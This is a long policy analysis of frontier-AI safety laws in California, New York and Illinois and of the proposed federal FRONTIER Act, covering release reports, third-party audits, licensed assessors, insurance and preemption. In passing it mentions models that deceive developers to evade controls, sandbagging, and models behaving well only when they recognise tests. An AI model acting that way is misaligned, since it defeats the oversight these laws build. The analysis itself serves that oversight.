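California's July 2025 draft would have required the release report to state how long outside assessors had access to the model before release, whether they were independent, and what limits the developer had placed on their work or on what they could tell the public and government officials. The enacted version requires only the "extent" of their involvement, and the other two states copied it. A reader of the resulting report could learn that an outside firm tested the model, but not that the firm had four days and couldn't publish its findings.

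The same draft required the framework to describe each topic "in specific detail". The legislature removed those words, and three business groups that still opposed the bill thanked it for changing the level of detail. New York then put "in detail" into its law, while Illinois, which legislated last, used California's wording. A company will probably publish one framework for all three states, so New York's wording may determine how detailed that framework is from January 2027.

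The Illinois Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, as Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes. The duty to publish release reports has no later start date, but the duty to have a framework begins a year later. During 2027, then, a developer's Illinois report will presumably summarise assessments it carried out under the framework it wrote for California.

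### Tests run outside the framework

Much depends on the phrase "conducted pursuant to the large frontier developer's frontier AI framework". In a hypothetical case, a developer's framework promises a virology exam and a week of expert red-teaming before each release. The model does well on both, but a research team at the company runs an uplift study on its own initiative and finds that novices using the model complete twice as many steps of a dangerous laboratory procedure as novices without it. The company then releases the model with a report that summarises the exam and the red-teaming but omits the study.

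On a plain reading, the company has complied. The framework didn't call for the study, so the company didn't conduct it "pursuant to" the framework. The legislature wrote "any assessment" in the neighbouring clause on internal use, which supports this reading because courts usually presume that different words in the same statute have different meanings. California's act does include an instruction to construe it liberally "to effectuate its purposes". That helps the case for disclosure, but a judge can't easily use it to delete a condition the legislature included.

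The definition of a framework gives the state a better argument. In all three laws, a framework consists of the developer's "documented technical and organizational protocols" for dealing with catastrophic risk, including assessing it. The definition depends on what a document does, not on its title or whether the company published it. If the research team followed a standing written procedure for uplift studies, that procedure arguably belongs to the framework. The company would then have to summarise the study, and it would also have failed to publish part of its framework. The argument doesn't work for a one-off experiment that followed no standing procedure, as is often the case in exploratory research.

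A company takes a greater risk if it relabels a test that its framework does promise. If it calls its red-teaming "product hardening" and has no other red-teaming to report, it has broken its own framework.

Several other clauses might apply to the uplift study. The most important is the ban on making "a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk". The study would contradict a claim in the company's report that the model gives novices no meaningful help with biological weapons. The law exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances, but a company with the study on file would struggle to use that exemption. But the ban doesn't cover silence, so a careful lawyer would advise the company to write only that the model scored below its threshold on the virology exam, which is true. A court might still find such a partial account misleading,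 but the state would have a harder case. The clause works best against companies that make broad reassuring claims, and it gives every company a reason to make fewer claims.

The duty to send summaries about internal use to the state covers only risks from the company's own use of its models. A study of what novices outside the company could do with the models probably wouldn't be covered, and the public never sees these summaries anyway.

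Incident reporting is even less likely to help. The laws' definition of a critical safety incident mostly requires actual harm. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but excludes deception in an evaluation designed to elicit it. Under the committee's July 2025 amendments, a model reaching one of the developer's own danger thresholds for the first time would also have counted as an incident, which the developer would have had to report to the attorney general within 15 days. The uplift study could have triggered that duty, depending on how the company had defined its threshold, but the legislature removed the provision before passing the bill.

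An employee who works on these risks could also report the study. California and Illinois protect such employees from retaliation if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public. New York's final law has no whistleblower clause, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). But a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services can make rules. It "may consider additional reporting or publication requirements", and could use this power to require summaries of all significant assessments. A company might object that this wording lets the office consider such requirements but not impose them.

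So the company could lawfully leave the study out of the release report, and whether outsiders learn of it depends on what else the company discloses and whether its employees speak up. But the "pursuant to" condition also keeps thousands of routine measurements out of the reports. It gives developers less reason to avoid testing than a broader duty would, because a researcher can try an unusual experiment without automatically triggering a public disclosure. A legislature could keep most of these benefits and close the most serious part of the gap by requiring the report to mention any result, whatever its source, that materially contradicts the report's summaries.

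### The Illinois audit

Illinois requires companies to have an outside auditor check whether they kept their promises. According to Latham & Watkins, this requirement has "no analog in California or New York law".

A company must retain an auditor every year, starting on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. The clause sets no deadline for the first report. The framework duty starts on the same day as the audit duty, so an auditor who began work in January 2028 would find almost no record of compliance with the framework under Illinois law.

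The auditor examines "compliance with the requirements of this Section", meaning Section 10 of the Act. Section 10 requires the company to write, publish and follow a framework, review it each year, publish release reports, and send summaries about internal use to the state. It also bans misleading statements, which matters for the uplift study because an auditor checking whether the company had misled the public about biological risk would have good reason to ask for research done outside the framework. The audit does not cover other parts of the Act, including incident reporting and whistleblower protection. The clause does not require the auditor to test a model or judge the quality of the framework.

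The auditor must report whether the developer has "substantially complied", a phrase the Act doesn't define. The auditor must also describe and explain any "material deviations" and recommend improvements to the developer's compliance processes. These provisions seem to call for an overall verdict plus a list of exceptions. If a developer ran 49 of 50 promised tests, an auditor could reasonably find substantial compliance. But if the missing test was the only one for biological weapons, the auditor should at least list it as a material deviation, and might well decline to find substantial compliance. The report must also contain a detailed assessment of internal controls, including whether the developer has given senior staff the authority to carry out its commitments.

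A favourable audit doesn't protect the developer from the state. The penalty clause applies to a company that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework", without the qualifier "substantially", so the attorney general could sue over a breach that the auditor considered minor.

Auditors need "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting with people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. A firm could have that experience without assigning such a person to this audit, although the report must list the personnel involved, so readers could notice. The auditor must also follow generally accepted auditing standards, but there is no settled set of these for AI.

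Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay for the audit, but it can't make the payment or its amount depend on the results. The report must disclose any conflicts of interest among the audit's personnel and explain how the firm manages them. These rules would bar a firm that owns shares in the developer, but they don't clearly bar one that also sells the developer consulting services or hopes to be hired again next year. The developer chooses its auditor without state approval.

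Auditors may see "all materials reasonably necessary" for their work, including unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the Act. In return, the developer may impose strict security rules, such as requiring auditors to read documents on its premises and restricting them from taking notes or copies. Some of these rules are sensible when the documents describe how to defeat a safeguard against weapons questions. But an auditor who can't take notes will find it hard to support a finding that the developer disputes.

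Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a high-level summary and a copy "with appropriate redactions", and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. It may redact what is necessary to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe and justify its redactions as far as those concerns allow. It must keep the unredacted report for as long as a frontier model is deployed, plus five years.

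The Act gives the state no right to demand that unredacted report. On request, the developer must give the agency and the attorney general access to it "with redactions", which are limited to the same permitted grounds. At most, this lets officials challenge redactions that go beyond those grounds. Yet the Act also exempts from public-records requests "any unredacted version of the third party audit report" that officials possess, so the legislature evidently expected that they might sometimes have one. A developer could hand it over voluntarily, and the attorney general could presumably seek it as evidence in a lawsuit, since the Act leaves existing legal remedies in place. But the attorney general would first have to decide to sue, perhaps based on a report with its most useful pages redacted.

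A developer that fails to have the audit done faces a penalty of up to $1 million, and up to $3 million for a later violation. Only the attorney general can bring the case. The first penalty is at most 0.2% of the annual revenue of the smallest company the audit duty covers, and a far smaller share for the biggest. The Act sets no penalty for an auditor who does careless work. An unfavourable audit isn't a violation, but it would give the attorney general leads to investigate. The developer would also have to publish it, which may worry a large company more than the fine.

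### How audit clauses came and went

Before Illinois succeeded, lawmakers in two other states had tried and failed to require audits. California's SB 1047, in 2024, would have required developers to hire an outside auditor to assess their compliance with the bill. It would have gone further than the Illinois law by having a new state board set the auditing standards and by letting the attorney general request unredacted records. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. His main stated objection was that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security", and that it ignored whether a system operated in a high-risk setting. The veto is therefore weak evidence that he objected to audits themselves.

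Newsom then set up the expert working group, whose final report in June 2025 called third-party risk assessment "essential" and argued that developers alone couldn't fully understand the risks of their technology. In July, the committee persuaded the author of SB 53, Senator Scott Wiener, to add an annual audit from 2030. The auditor would have assessed whether the developer had substantially complied with its safety protocol, as the bill then called the framework, and whether any part of the protocol "has not been stated clearly enough to determine" compliance. Auditors would have sent a summary directly to the attorney general, and could have faced a penalty of up to $10,000 for violations.

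To justify the requirement, the committee compared developers that assess themselves to students who grade their own exams. It also cited the working group's history of the energy industry, whose internal documents predicted serious harms from its products, and suggested that earlier independent audits could have changed the course of the climate crisis. The committee offered little support for this large claim. It was more persuasive on the shortage of qualified auditors, arguing that a legal requirement that started more than four years later would give firms a reason to enter the market and time to prepare.

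By September the bill no longer included the audit. The committee's second analysis lists its removal first among several changes that narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns", along with a higher revenue threshold and a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The analysis doesn't link the audit's removal to a particular opponent. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups wanted further changes. They argued that a $1 million fine was excessive for "a possible paperwork error", asked for at least 60 days to correct violations, and warned that thieves or foreign adversaries might obtain the summaries sent to the state. They also wanted the law to focus on how risky a model is, regardless of its developer's size. Their concerns about keeping information secret would apply more strongly to an audit, because it gives another organisation access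 to the company's files.

New York's RAISE Act followed a similar course. Early drafts required an independent audit, but the final version does not. The California committee's July 2025 analysis describes the bill awaiting the governor's signature as requiring one, but the analysis links to an earlier print than the one she signed, so legislators may have dropped the audit before they passed the bill in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and signed the amendments on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendments replaced much of the text with California's, as MultiState reports.

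Illinois moved quickly by comparison. Its Senate passed SB 315 on May 21, 2026, after a floor amendment had replaced the bill's entire text, and the legislature finished its work eight days later, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Organisational requirement in Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB0315)* (2026). The audit will start two years earlier than California's would have. At the signing, supporters defended the law as a whole more than the audit. Governor JB Pritzker said the alternative was to allow "a handful of actors to evade accountability", the Daily Herald reported, and he blamed Congress and the president for failing to pass a similar law. Senator Mary Edly-Allen, the sponsor, wanted safeguards in place "before a preventable catastrophe occurs", according to the Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*.

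The Illinois legislature also kept weaker federal rules from replacing the audit. A developer can comply with the Act by following a federal law that the state has designated as equivalent, but the state can designate a law only if it requires independent audits at least substantially equivalent to the Act's.

### The weak framework

The main criticism of this approach is that a company complies most easily by promising least. A developer that promises outside testers 20 business days with each model and gives them 15 has broken its framework and could be fined. A second developer, which promises only to "consult external experts where appropriate", still complies if it decides that this is never appropriate. The law therefore punishes the more careful company, whose lawyers will over time suggest that it adopt the second company's wording.

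The statutes partly answer this objection. A framework has to address all ten topics, and the state can fine a developer for failing to publish a "compliant document", so a company that leaves out cybersecurity or internal use risks a fine. One of the topics is how the developer approaches "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". A company doesn't have to adopt these, but if it ignores them, its published framework will make that fairly obvious. New York's "in detail" requirement is more useful still, because a promise to consult experts where appropriate is hard to call detailed if it doesn't explain who decides or on what grounds.

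Publication also makes it harder to weaken a framework quietly. A developer that makes a material change must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. This constrains companies that care about their reputation, but it doesn't prohibit any change. A company could relax a commitment on Monday, release a model on Wednesday and publish the change and its justification four weeks later. The attorney general might argue that the previously published version still bound the company on Wednesday, but none of the three texts settles whether it did.

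The Illinois audit will show whether a developer kept its promises, however modest they were. California's abandoned clause would have dealt with vague promises more directly by requiring the auditor to list every passage too vague to check, which would have included "where appropriate". Illinois gives auditors no such instruction, so an auditor there might report substantial compliance with the same passage because there was nothing to violate.

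For now, the EU's Code of Practice may be the best protection against weak frameworks. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have all signed its Safety and Security chapter, according to Kodama and Chen, and the Code sets minimum standards for evaluation that no American state sets. A company that already has to meet those standards in Europe has less to gain from promising less in California. Developers that haven't signed or don't sell in Europe are under less pressure.

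In the findings at the start of SB 53, California's legislators described its aim as "more transparency" and accepted that collective safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care". A state that wanted more could keep the framework and add a few minimum terms, such as a number of days for outside testing, while leaving the choice of tests to the developer. Illinois could also add California's question about clarity to its audit before the first auditors start work in 2028.

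## Third view: define the duty by who is licensed to perform it

Illinois will let a developer hire any auditor with "demonstrated competence", and no official checks that competence before the work starts. Under a licensing law, the government approves assessors in advance, and only their work satisfies the duty.

*Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil, 2026) traces the idea to Gillian Hadfield, who developed it as "regulatory markets", in which governments license private regulators and AI developers must pay for their oversight. Dean Ball compares his version to bank supervision, and the nonprofit Fathom turned that version into model legislation. In these proposals, the private assessors are independent verification organisations (IVOs). In July 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act, which is still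 a bill. Fathom calls it the most complete federal framework yet for outside verification.

### The case for a licence

A licence makes compliance easy to check, because an official only has to find out whether the assessor held one when it did the work. Nobody has to argue about whether a ten-question quiz is an evaluation. A consultant who spends two days confirming that the safety documents exist can't satisfy the duty without persuading a regulator that this is a sound method. A company also gains little by renaming its red team the product hardening group, because its own red-teaming never counted towards this duty and a licensed assessor can ask for the results whatever the team is called.

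Licensing also allows quality control before the work begins. A licensing office can turn away an applicant that employs no biologists before that applicant assesses biological risk for any developer. Early screening matters because an attorney general who receives a poor audit in 2029 can't easily find out what a good one would have shown a year earlier.

Finally, methods can change without new legislation. As Weil summarises the argument, legislators and agencies understand frontier models less well than the companies that build them, and rules fixed in advance can't keep up. Private assessors are closer to the technology and compete with one another, so supporters expect them to set better technical standards. An IVO could start using a better test for sandbagging within a month of its publication.

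### How the FRONTIER Act defines an assessment

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines an assessment as "a review conducted by an IVO licensed under section 5". The IVO must judge whether a very large developer's frontier AI framework, governance, risk monitoring and safeguards are adequate. A review by anyone else isn't an assessment, however thorough. Very large developers are those with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years.

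The bill also requires an annual compliance audit, in much the same words as the Illinois law, and the auditor needs no licence.

| | Compliance audit | IVO assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Who must have it | Large and very large developers | Very large developers |
| Who may do it | Any competent third party with no financial interest in the developer | A licensed IVO |
| What it must decide | Whether the developer has substantially complied with its own framework | Whether the framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards are adequate |
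| How often | Every year | Continuously, with a report at least every six months |
| Security limits on the assessor | The developer may restrict note-taking and copying | Limits must be "narrowly tailored" |
| When the duty starts | One year after enactment | One year after the first licence goes to an IVO that can take on a client |

The difference matters most for weak frameworks. An IVO would have to judge whether a promise to consult experts "where appropriate" is good enough, and recommend a change if it isn't. The federal audit is also narrower than Illinois's, which covers release reports and the ban on misleading statements as well as the framework.

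Under the bill, safeguards are adequate if the model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and size of both. Suppose an IVO expects a model to speed up the search for new antibiotics, but finds that it slightly raises the chance of someone building a biological weapon. The licence gives the IVO authority to decide whether the benefit outweighs the risk, but the IVO still has to put a value on the antibiotics, which no safety test can measure. Another licensed IVO might value them less and reach the opposite conclusion from the same results.

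The definition also does not require an IVO to test a model. An IVO could in principle review a framework, governance and safeguards by reading documents and interviewing staff. Whether it has to do more would depend on federal regulations, which must set minimum requirements for assessments, and on the methods the IVO promised in its licence application.

The definition also causes a drafting problem, because the bill uses "assessment" elsewhere in its ordinary sense. For instance, any developer releasing a new frontier model must publish information about each "assessment of catastrophic risk" it conducted under its framework. If the definition applied there, only reviews by licensed IVOs would count. A developer would not have to report its own virology exam, and companies too small to need an IVO would have nothing to report. A court would probably reject that reading because it makes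 the clause pointless for most of the companies it covers. The drafters could remove the risk by defining "IVO assessment" instead.

### Getting and losing a licence

A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would issue the licences. Within 180 days of enactment, the Under Secretary must write rules on applications, conflicts of interest and funding. Each applicant must submit a plan setting out its benchmarks and methods, how it will keep them current, and how it will prescribe corrective action and check that the developer has taken it. The plan must also name any subcontractors and give the technical qualifications of the people doing the work. To grant a licence, the Under Secretary must find that every element of the plan is adequate and that the applicant is independent of the AI industry.

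An IVO would have to be independent of the AI industry, but it would earn its assessment fees from a handful of very large developers, so on a strict reading no working IVO could keep its licence. The Under Secretary would presumably interpret the test as ruling out other ties, such as shares in a developer or consulting work for one. The EU's Code of Practice has a more workable test, which requires an evaluator to be independent only of the developer whose model it examines.

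The Under Secretary must revoke an IVO's licence if its plan is materially misleading, if it departs from the plan in a way that seriously impairs its work, if it loses its independence, if it breaks its duties under the Act, or if it relies on methods that new technology has made obsolete. Under the last ground, the Under Secretary could withdraw a licence without waiting for Congress if models learned to recognise the IVO's tests and behave well only during them.

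An IVO also loses its licence if models it has verified turn out to lack acceptable safeguards, unless it reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer then failed to carry out. This gives an IVO a strong reason to put its doubts in writing.

Revocation is nearly the only penalty an IVO faces. The bill forbids IVOs from knowingly making material misrepresentations, but the fines in that section apply to developers. An IVO is also immune from lawsuits over catastrophic harm from a model it assessed, unless its wilful misconduct caused death or serious physical injury. The plaintiff must prove that by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in most civil cases. Some protection is probably necessary, since few firms would assess a model if they might have to pay for billions of dollars of damage it caused. But the immunity means that an IVO that is careless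 but honest has little to fear besides losing its licence.

### What a licensed assessor can see and do

A developer must give its IVO timely access, on request, to unredacted materials, records, staff and systems. If the developer imposes a material limit on that access, the IVO must describe the limit in its report.

This would help with the earlier example of an uplift study that a developer ran outside its framework. The FRONTIER Act keeps the states' "pursuant to" condition, so the developer could still leave the study out of its release report. (The bill does forbid developers to knowingly "convey a false impression" in that report, which covers selective accounts better than the state bans do.) But an IVO that asked for all the company's research on biological risk would get the study, and would have to report any weakness it revealed. The IVO would need to know to ask, because the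 developer has no general duty to volunteer such work.

Each report goes to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time. The developer then has 14 days to tell the IVO what it will do about any recommendations, and the IVO has another seven to give its opinion on whether that is enough. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must send the Under Secretary a summary that includes this opinion and publish a redacted copy of the report. Unlike officials in Illinois, the Under Secretary and the US attorney general could see the unredacted report whenever they asked.

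If new information undermines an earlier favourable finding, the IVO must file a supplemental report within seven days. The Under Secretary can order an extra assessment at any time, for instance to check whether a result can be reproduced.

An IVO that determines that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce as soon as practicable, and within 72 hours, so that the Secretary can consider an emergency order restricting the model. The IVO can't restrict the model on its own. For less urgent problems, the bill requires a developer to respond to recommendations but doesn't directly require it to accept them, though the regulations must say when corrective action is mandatory. A developer that refuses access, fails to respond or never hires an IVO faces a fine of up to $1 million for each day the violation continues.

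### The June draft and the November rewrite

The FRONTIER Act grew out of a much longer discussion draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), which the same two sponsors released in June. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the draft ran to 269 pages and applied its main safety duties to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Under the draft, CAISI, the federal body that tests frontier models, would have certified the IVOs.

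The draft gave licensed assessors a more modest task. According to Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026), every large developer would have had to retain a qualified IVO to confirm that the developer was complying with its own framework. IVOs may also have had some role in judging adequacy, since the sponsors' summary (Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte, *Section-by-Section Summary*) lists "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation" among the defined terms. Under the July bill, any competent firm can check compliance, and only very large developers need a licensed IVO. Compliance audits can therefore begin before the government has licensed anyone, but fewer companies need a licensed assessor.

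According to Capitol Releases, the sponsors revised the draft over seven weeks and narrowed its pre-emption of state law, and the advocacy group Public Knowledge, which had opposed the draft, endorsed the bill. The sponsors also dropped the draft's protections for whistleblowers. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a critique of the bill, points out that an employee could still report a safety incident to the Under Secretary but might lose their job for it. The omission would also hurt IVOs, because an IVO receives only what it asks for, and a worried employee is often best able to tell it what to request.

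As of early December 2026, Congress has passed neither text. The House referred the FRONTIER Act to two committees on July 23, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), and the bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January unless both chambers pass it first. On November 19, Trahan released a summary of an updated version, with the full text to follow, Targeted News Service reported. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who hasn't agreed to the changes. The new version would also make developers undergo audits of recursive self-improvement, meaning the use of AI to develop further AI while people play only a small part.

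Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January, but that doesn't guarantee a law. At a December 1 panel described in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026), an industry representative expected some federal action but questioned how comprehensive it would be, while a Utah legislator and a privacy advocate doubted that a law would pass within a year. For now, the main federal commitment on auditing is an accord that President Trump and the heads of the largest AI companies signed in September. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) explains that the accord includes internal and external safety audits but is voluntary.

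### Accreditation in the states and the EU

State versions of the idea have mostly offered developers a reward for using an approved assessor. California's SB 813, which Fathom backed, would have protected a developer from tort liability (being sued for harm it caused) if it met standards set by a private body accredited by the attorney general. The bill failed this year. Connecticut enacted a pilot that lets its consumer-protection department approve up to five IVOs. Weil reports that their certification would help a company in court without shielding it completely. Virginia has told a state commission to study the approach.

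A voluntary scheme avoids imposing a duty that nobody is yet qualified to carry out. But it lets the riskiest developer opt out, and the reward can distort what the others do. Weil argues that a full liability shield replaces a developer's broad incentive to reduce risk with a narrow incentive to do whatever earns the shield. Connecticut's partial protection seems safer, because a certified company could still lose in court if its precautions were poor.

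The EU does not license evaluators. It relies on the Code of Practice's criteria for skill and independence, and on the AI Office's October 2026 report on what it expects of evaluators. In practice, the developer first decides whether an evaluator meets these criteria, and the AI Office can disagree later. Tests by an evaluator that falls short can still contribute to the developer's own evaluation of the model, but they don't satisfy the commitment to involve an independent evaluator.

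The European approach therefore allows the use of a university laboratory that has an excellent biology team but doesn't want to become a regulated business. The American bill would allow this only if the laboratory worked as a subcontractor to a licensed IVO, which would remain responsible for its work. The European approach also leaves more room for argument about who is qualified, which a licence is meant to settle.

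### Developers choose and pay their assessors

The most serious objection to the FRONTIER Act is that each developer would choose and pay its own IVO. Weil compares this to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when securities issuers shopped for an agency that would rate them favourably. An IVO that wants repeat business has the same reason to be lenient. Competition between IVOs strengthens that incentive, although supporters of the model rely on competition to improve standards. Because there are only a few very large developers, an IVO that lost one as a client could lose a big share of its income.

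The bill protects auditors' independence unevenly. It bars developers from tying payment for the ordinary compliance audit to the results, but it has no such ban for the more important IVO assessment, where it leaves conflicts of interest to regulation. It also doesn't stop a developer from replacing an IVO after a critical report. The rules that do help are the simultaneous delivery of reports, the Under Secretary's power to order a second assessment, and the threat of losing the licence. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would also report every year on whether IVOs were independent.

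Weil doubts that a licensing office could police the market. To catch a lenient assessor, the office would need enough expertise to second-guess technical judgements, and if government had that expertise, much of the reason to use private assessors would disappear. He somewhat overstates the problem, because an office with twenty good specialists could repeat a few important tests each year and compare the results, though it couldn't follow daily work inside every major developer. But his argument does show that licensing can't make up for a weak regulator. Revoking a licence is also a slow punishment, because catastrophes are rare and a lenient assessor might approve poor safeguards for years before anyone noticed.

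Supporters of IVOs often point to Underwriters Laboratories, whose safety mark appears on billions of products even though manufacturers pay for the tests. Weil answers that the people who buy these products are usually the ones a fault would hurt, so they want honest testing. Much of the danger from a frontier model, however, falls on people who never bought it. He adds that the laboratory began in 1894 with the support of fire insurers, who lost money when buildings burned.

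Because of that history, Weil, a law professor and fellow of the Institute for Law & AI, would instead require AI developers to carry liability insurance and make the insurer the assessor. The insurer would have to pay claims if it underestimated the risk, and would lose the client to a competitor if it overestimated it. It would monitor the developer throughout the policy and could refuse to continue coverage until the developer fixed a problem. It could hire the same specialists as an IVO, or pay an independent firm to evaluate the model. The government would set the minimum coverage and check that insurers could pay, but wouldn't need to decide which models were safe.

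One objection is that insurers have no record of AI catastrophes to base prices on. Weil replies that insurers covered satellite launches and nuclear reactors before they had loss records for either, and that they can charge more when they have little evidence. A developer whose models were hard to evaluate would then pay a higher premium, which would give it a reason to be more open.

Insurance is weaker for the largest disasters. Weil accepts that an insurer can't lose more money than it has, so a remote chance of a trillion-dollar loss would barely affect the premium. Insurers could plausibly cover losses near the $1 billion threshold in frontier AI laws, but not the worst outcomes those laws are meant to prevent. Weil wants continued public oversight for those outcomes. He also suggests making all frontier developers share the cost of a catastrophe any one of them causes, as American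 nuclear operators do.

He thinks Congress could amend the FRONTIER Act to add insurance, since the bill already provides for licensed assessors and federal oversight. A smaller change would keep the IVOs but let the Under Secretary assign one to each developer and pay it from a common fee. Developers would still bear the cost, but an IVO would no longer have to please the developer to get next year's work. Assignment wouldn't make an IVO pay for its mistakes, as insurance would, but it would work equally well for risks too large to insure.

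### Expertise outside the companies

Many of the people who best understand how to test frontier models work for the companies that build them. Others have recently left those companies or own shares in them, so strict independence rules might exclude these experts. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, Fathom's case for IVOs in the Washington Examiner, acknowledges that the science is nowhere near what serious oversight needs, though a few independent labs are making progress.

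The bill addresses gaps in an IVO's expertise by letting it question the developer's staff and hire subcontractors. For example, an IVO with a strong cybersecurity team could pay a biology laboratory to run an uplift study, if the laboratory met the same conflict-of-interest rules. An outsider can also see that a developer skipped a test it had promised without knowing how to build a model. But judging whether the remaining risk is acceptable is much harder, and the bill gives that task to the IVO. Expertise is therefore a bigger problem for the licensed assessment than for the compliance audit.

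Licensing also doesn't settle what these experts should measure. At the December panel, Matt Schruers of the Computer & Communications Industry Association argued that lawmakers first have to define what an audit measures and against what standard. He suggested using established bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization. If every IVO wrote its own plan without a shared standard, two IVOs' reports on similar companies might be impossible to compare. The Under Secretary's minimum requirements could prevent that, but more detailed requirements would leave IVOs less freedom to change their methods.

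### No duty until someone holds a licence

The duty to retain an IVO begins one year after the Under Secretary first licenses one "with capacity to accept an engagement". The bill sets a deadline for the licensing rules but none for the first licence. If no applicant qualified, or if the Under Secretary was slow or unwilling to approve one, very large developers would not need an assessment.

If Congress had passed the bill on March 1, 2027, the licensing rules would be due that August, and compliance audits would start by March 2028. If the first IVO were licensed in April 2028, very large developers would have until April 2029 to retain one. The first report might not arrive until October 2029, more than two and a half years after enactment.

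Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objects that this market will take years to set up, while the bill's pre-emption of state law would take effect immediately and never expire. In this example, the gap in auditing would be fairly short, because the Illinois audit duty doesn't start until January 2028 and federal compliance audits would follow two months later. The loss of published frameworks would matter more, because California already requires them and the federal requirement wouldn't begin until a year after enactment.

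Delaying the duty until an IVO has capacity is fair to developers, which shouldn't face daily fines for failing to hire an assessor that doesn't exist. But the clause doesn't fully protect them, because one IVO with room for one client would start the countdown for every very large developer, and the others might still find nobody to hire a year later. Congress could address both problems by giving more time to any developer that shows no IVO is available, and by having CAISI carry out assessments in the meantime. It could also delay pre-emption of each state duty until the matching federal duty begins.

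### Could a state keep its audit under another name?

Section 9 of the bill bars states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, incident reporting, and third-party auditing and verification. Although the bill defines the federal duty by the assessor's licence, Section 9 defines the auditing area by function. That area includes any "assessment, audit, evaluation, certification, attestation, or verification" of a developer's work on catastrophic risk by someone other than the developer, as well as requirements to obtain a certificate or to give an outside assessor access to a model.

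This makes relabelling useless. If Illinois replaced its audit with an annual "safety inspection" by outside engineers, the engineers would still be verifying the developer's compliance.

Illinois might argue instead that its audit isn't a "new" obligation, because the state enacted it before the federal law. The sponsors clearly intend the clause to cover existing laws. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets, and the clause forbids states to "enforce" such laws as well as to adopt them. But a court would start with the text, and "new" is an odd word for a law already enacted.

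A state would have more success if it changed the substance of the duty:

- It could require developers to red-team their own models before release. The auditing clause covers only work by others, so this duty seems to fall outside all three areas. The state couldn't make developers publish the results, though, and a company might still argue that the duty conflicts with the federal scheme.
- It could refuse to buy AI systems from developers without an independent audit, because the bill preserves state rules on government procurement. A large state might have enough buying power for this to matter.
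- It could require outside testing of chatbots for dangers to children, which the bill also leaves to the states.
- It could offer certification as an option. Connecticut's pilot would probably survive on this ground, since a voluntary benefit imposes no obligation.
- It could pay its own experts to test a publicly available model through an ordinary account, which requires nothing from the developer.

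ARI worries that courts could make the opposite error and apply a clause meant for catastrophic risk to state laws that protect patients and consumers. The savings clause for generally applicable laws would give less protection to a state law written specifically for AI developers.

Trahan's rewrite, as summarized in November, would convert the clause to "floor preemption", so that state laws more protective than the federal act would survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Illinois could then keep the word "audit" but would have to show that its version was more protective. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) asks who would decide that. The result would also depend on how the laws were compared. If a court compared only the audit clauses, Illinois would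 have a good case, because its auditor checks more of the developer's duties. If the court compared the two laws as a whole, a very large developer could reply that the federal one was more protective, because it also requires a licensed assessor to judge whether the developer's safeguards are adequate.

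## Fourth view: let government evaluate the model or inspect the company

Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer would still choose and pay its licensed assessor. The fourth view is that public officials should instead examine the developer themselves or appoint the people who do.

The best argument for this view is that what a developer calls its own work matters little if officials can read any file, question any engineer and run any test. An official with an employee's access can search for every recorded attack on the model and read what happened, even if the product hardening group ran the attack. Officials can also run their own tests instead of relying on a developer's shallow ones.

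Governments also know things that private assessors don't. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a proposal for a federal law, lists classified intelligence, expertise in defending against biological and nuclear weapons, and secure computing among the capabilities no private company can replicate. An evaluator who knows where real weapons programmes got stuck can check whether a model helps at those points.

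Government access doesn't replace the developer's duty to test. If a company never ran an uplift study, officials won't find one in its files and will have to run it themselves. The law must also specify which companies officials may examine.

Government can evaluate a model on demand, test every new model before release, or visit the company repeatedly, even supervising it continuously. The EU has chosen evaluation on demand. In the summer of 2026, the United States moved towards testing before release, largely without a statute. Continuous supervision is routine in banking and nuclear power, but for AI it is still a proposal.

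### Evaluation on demand in the EU

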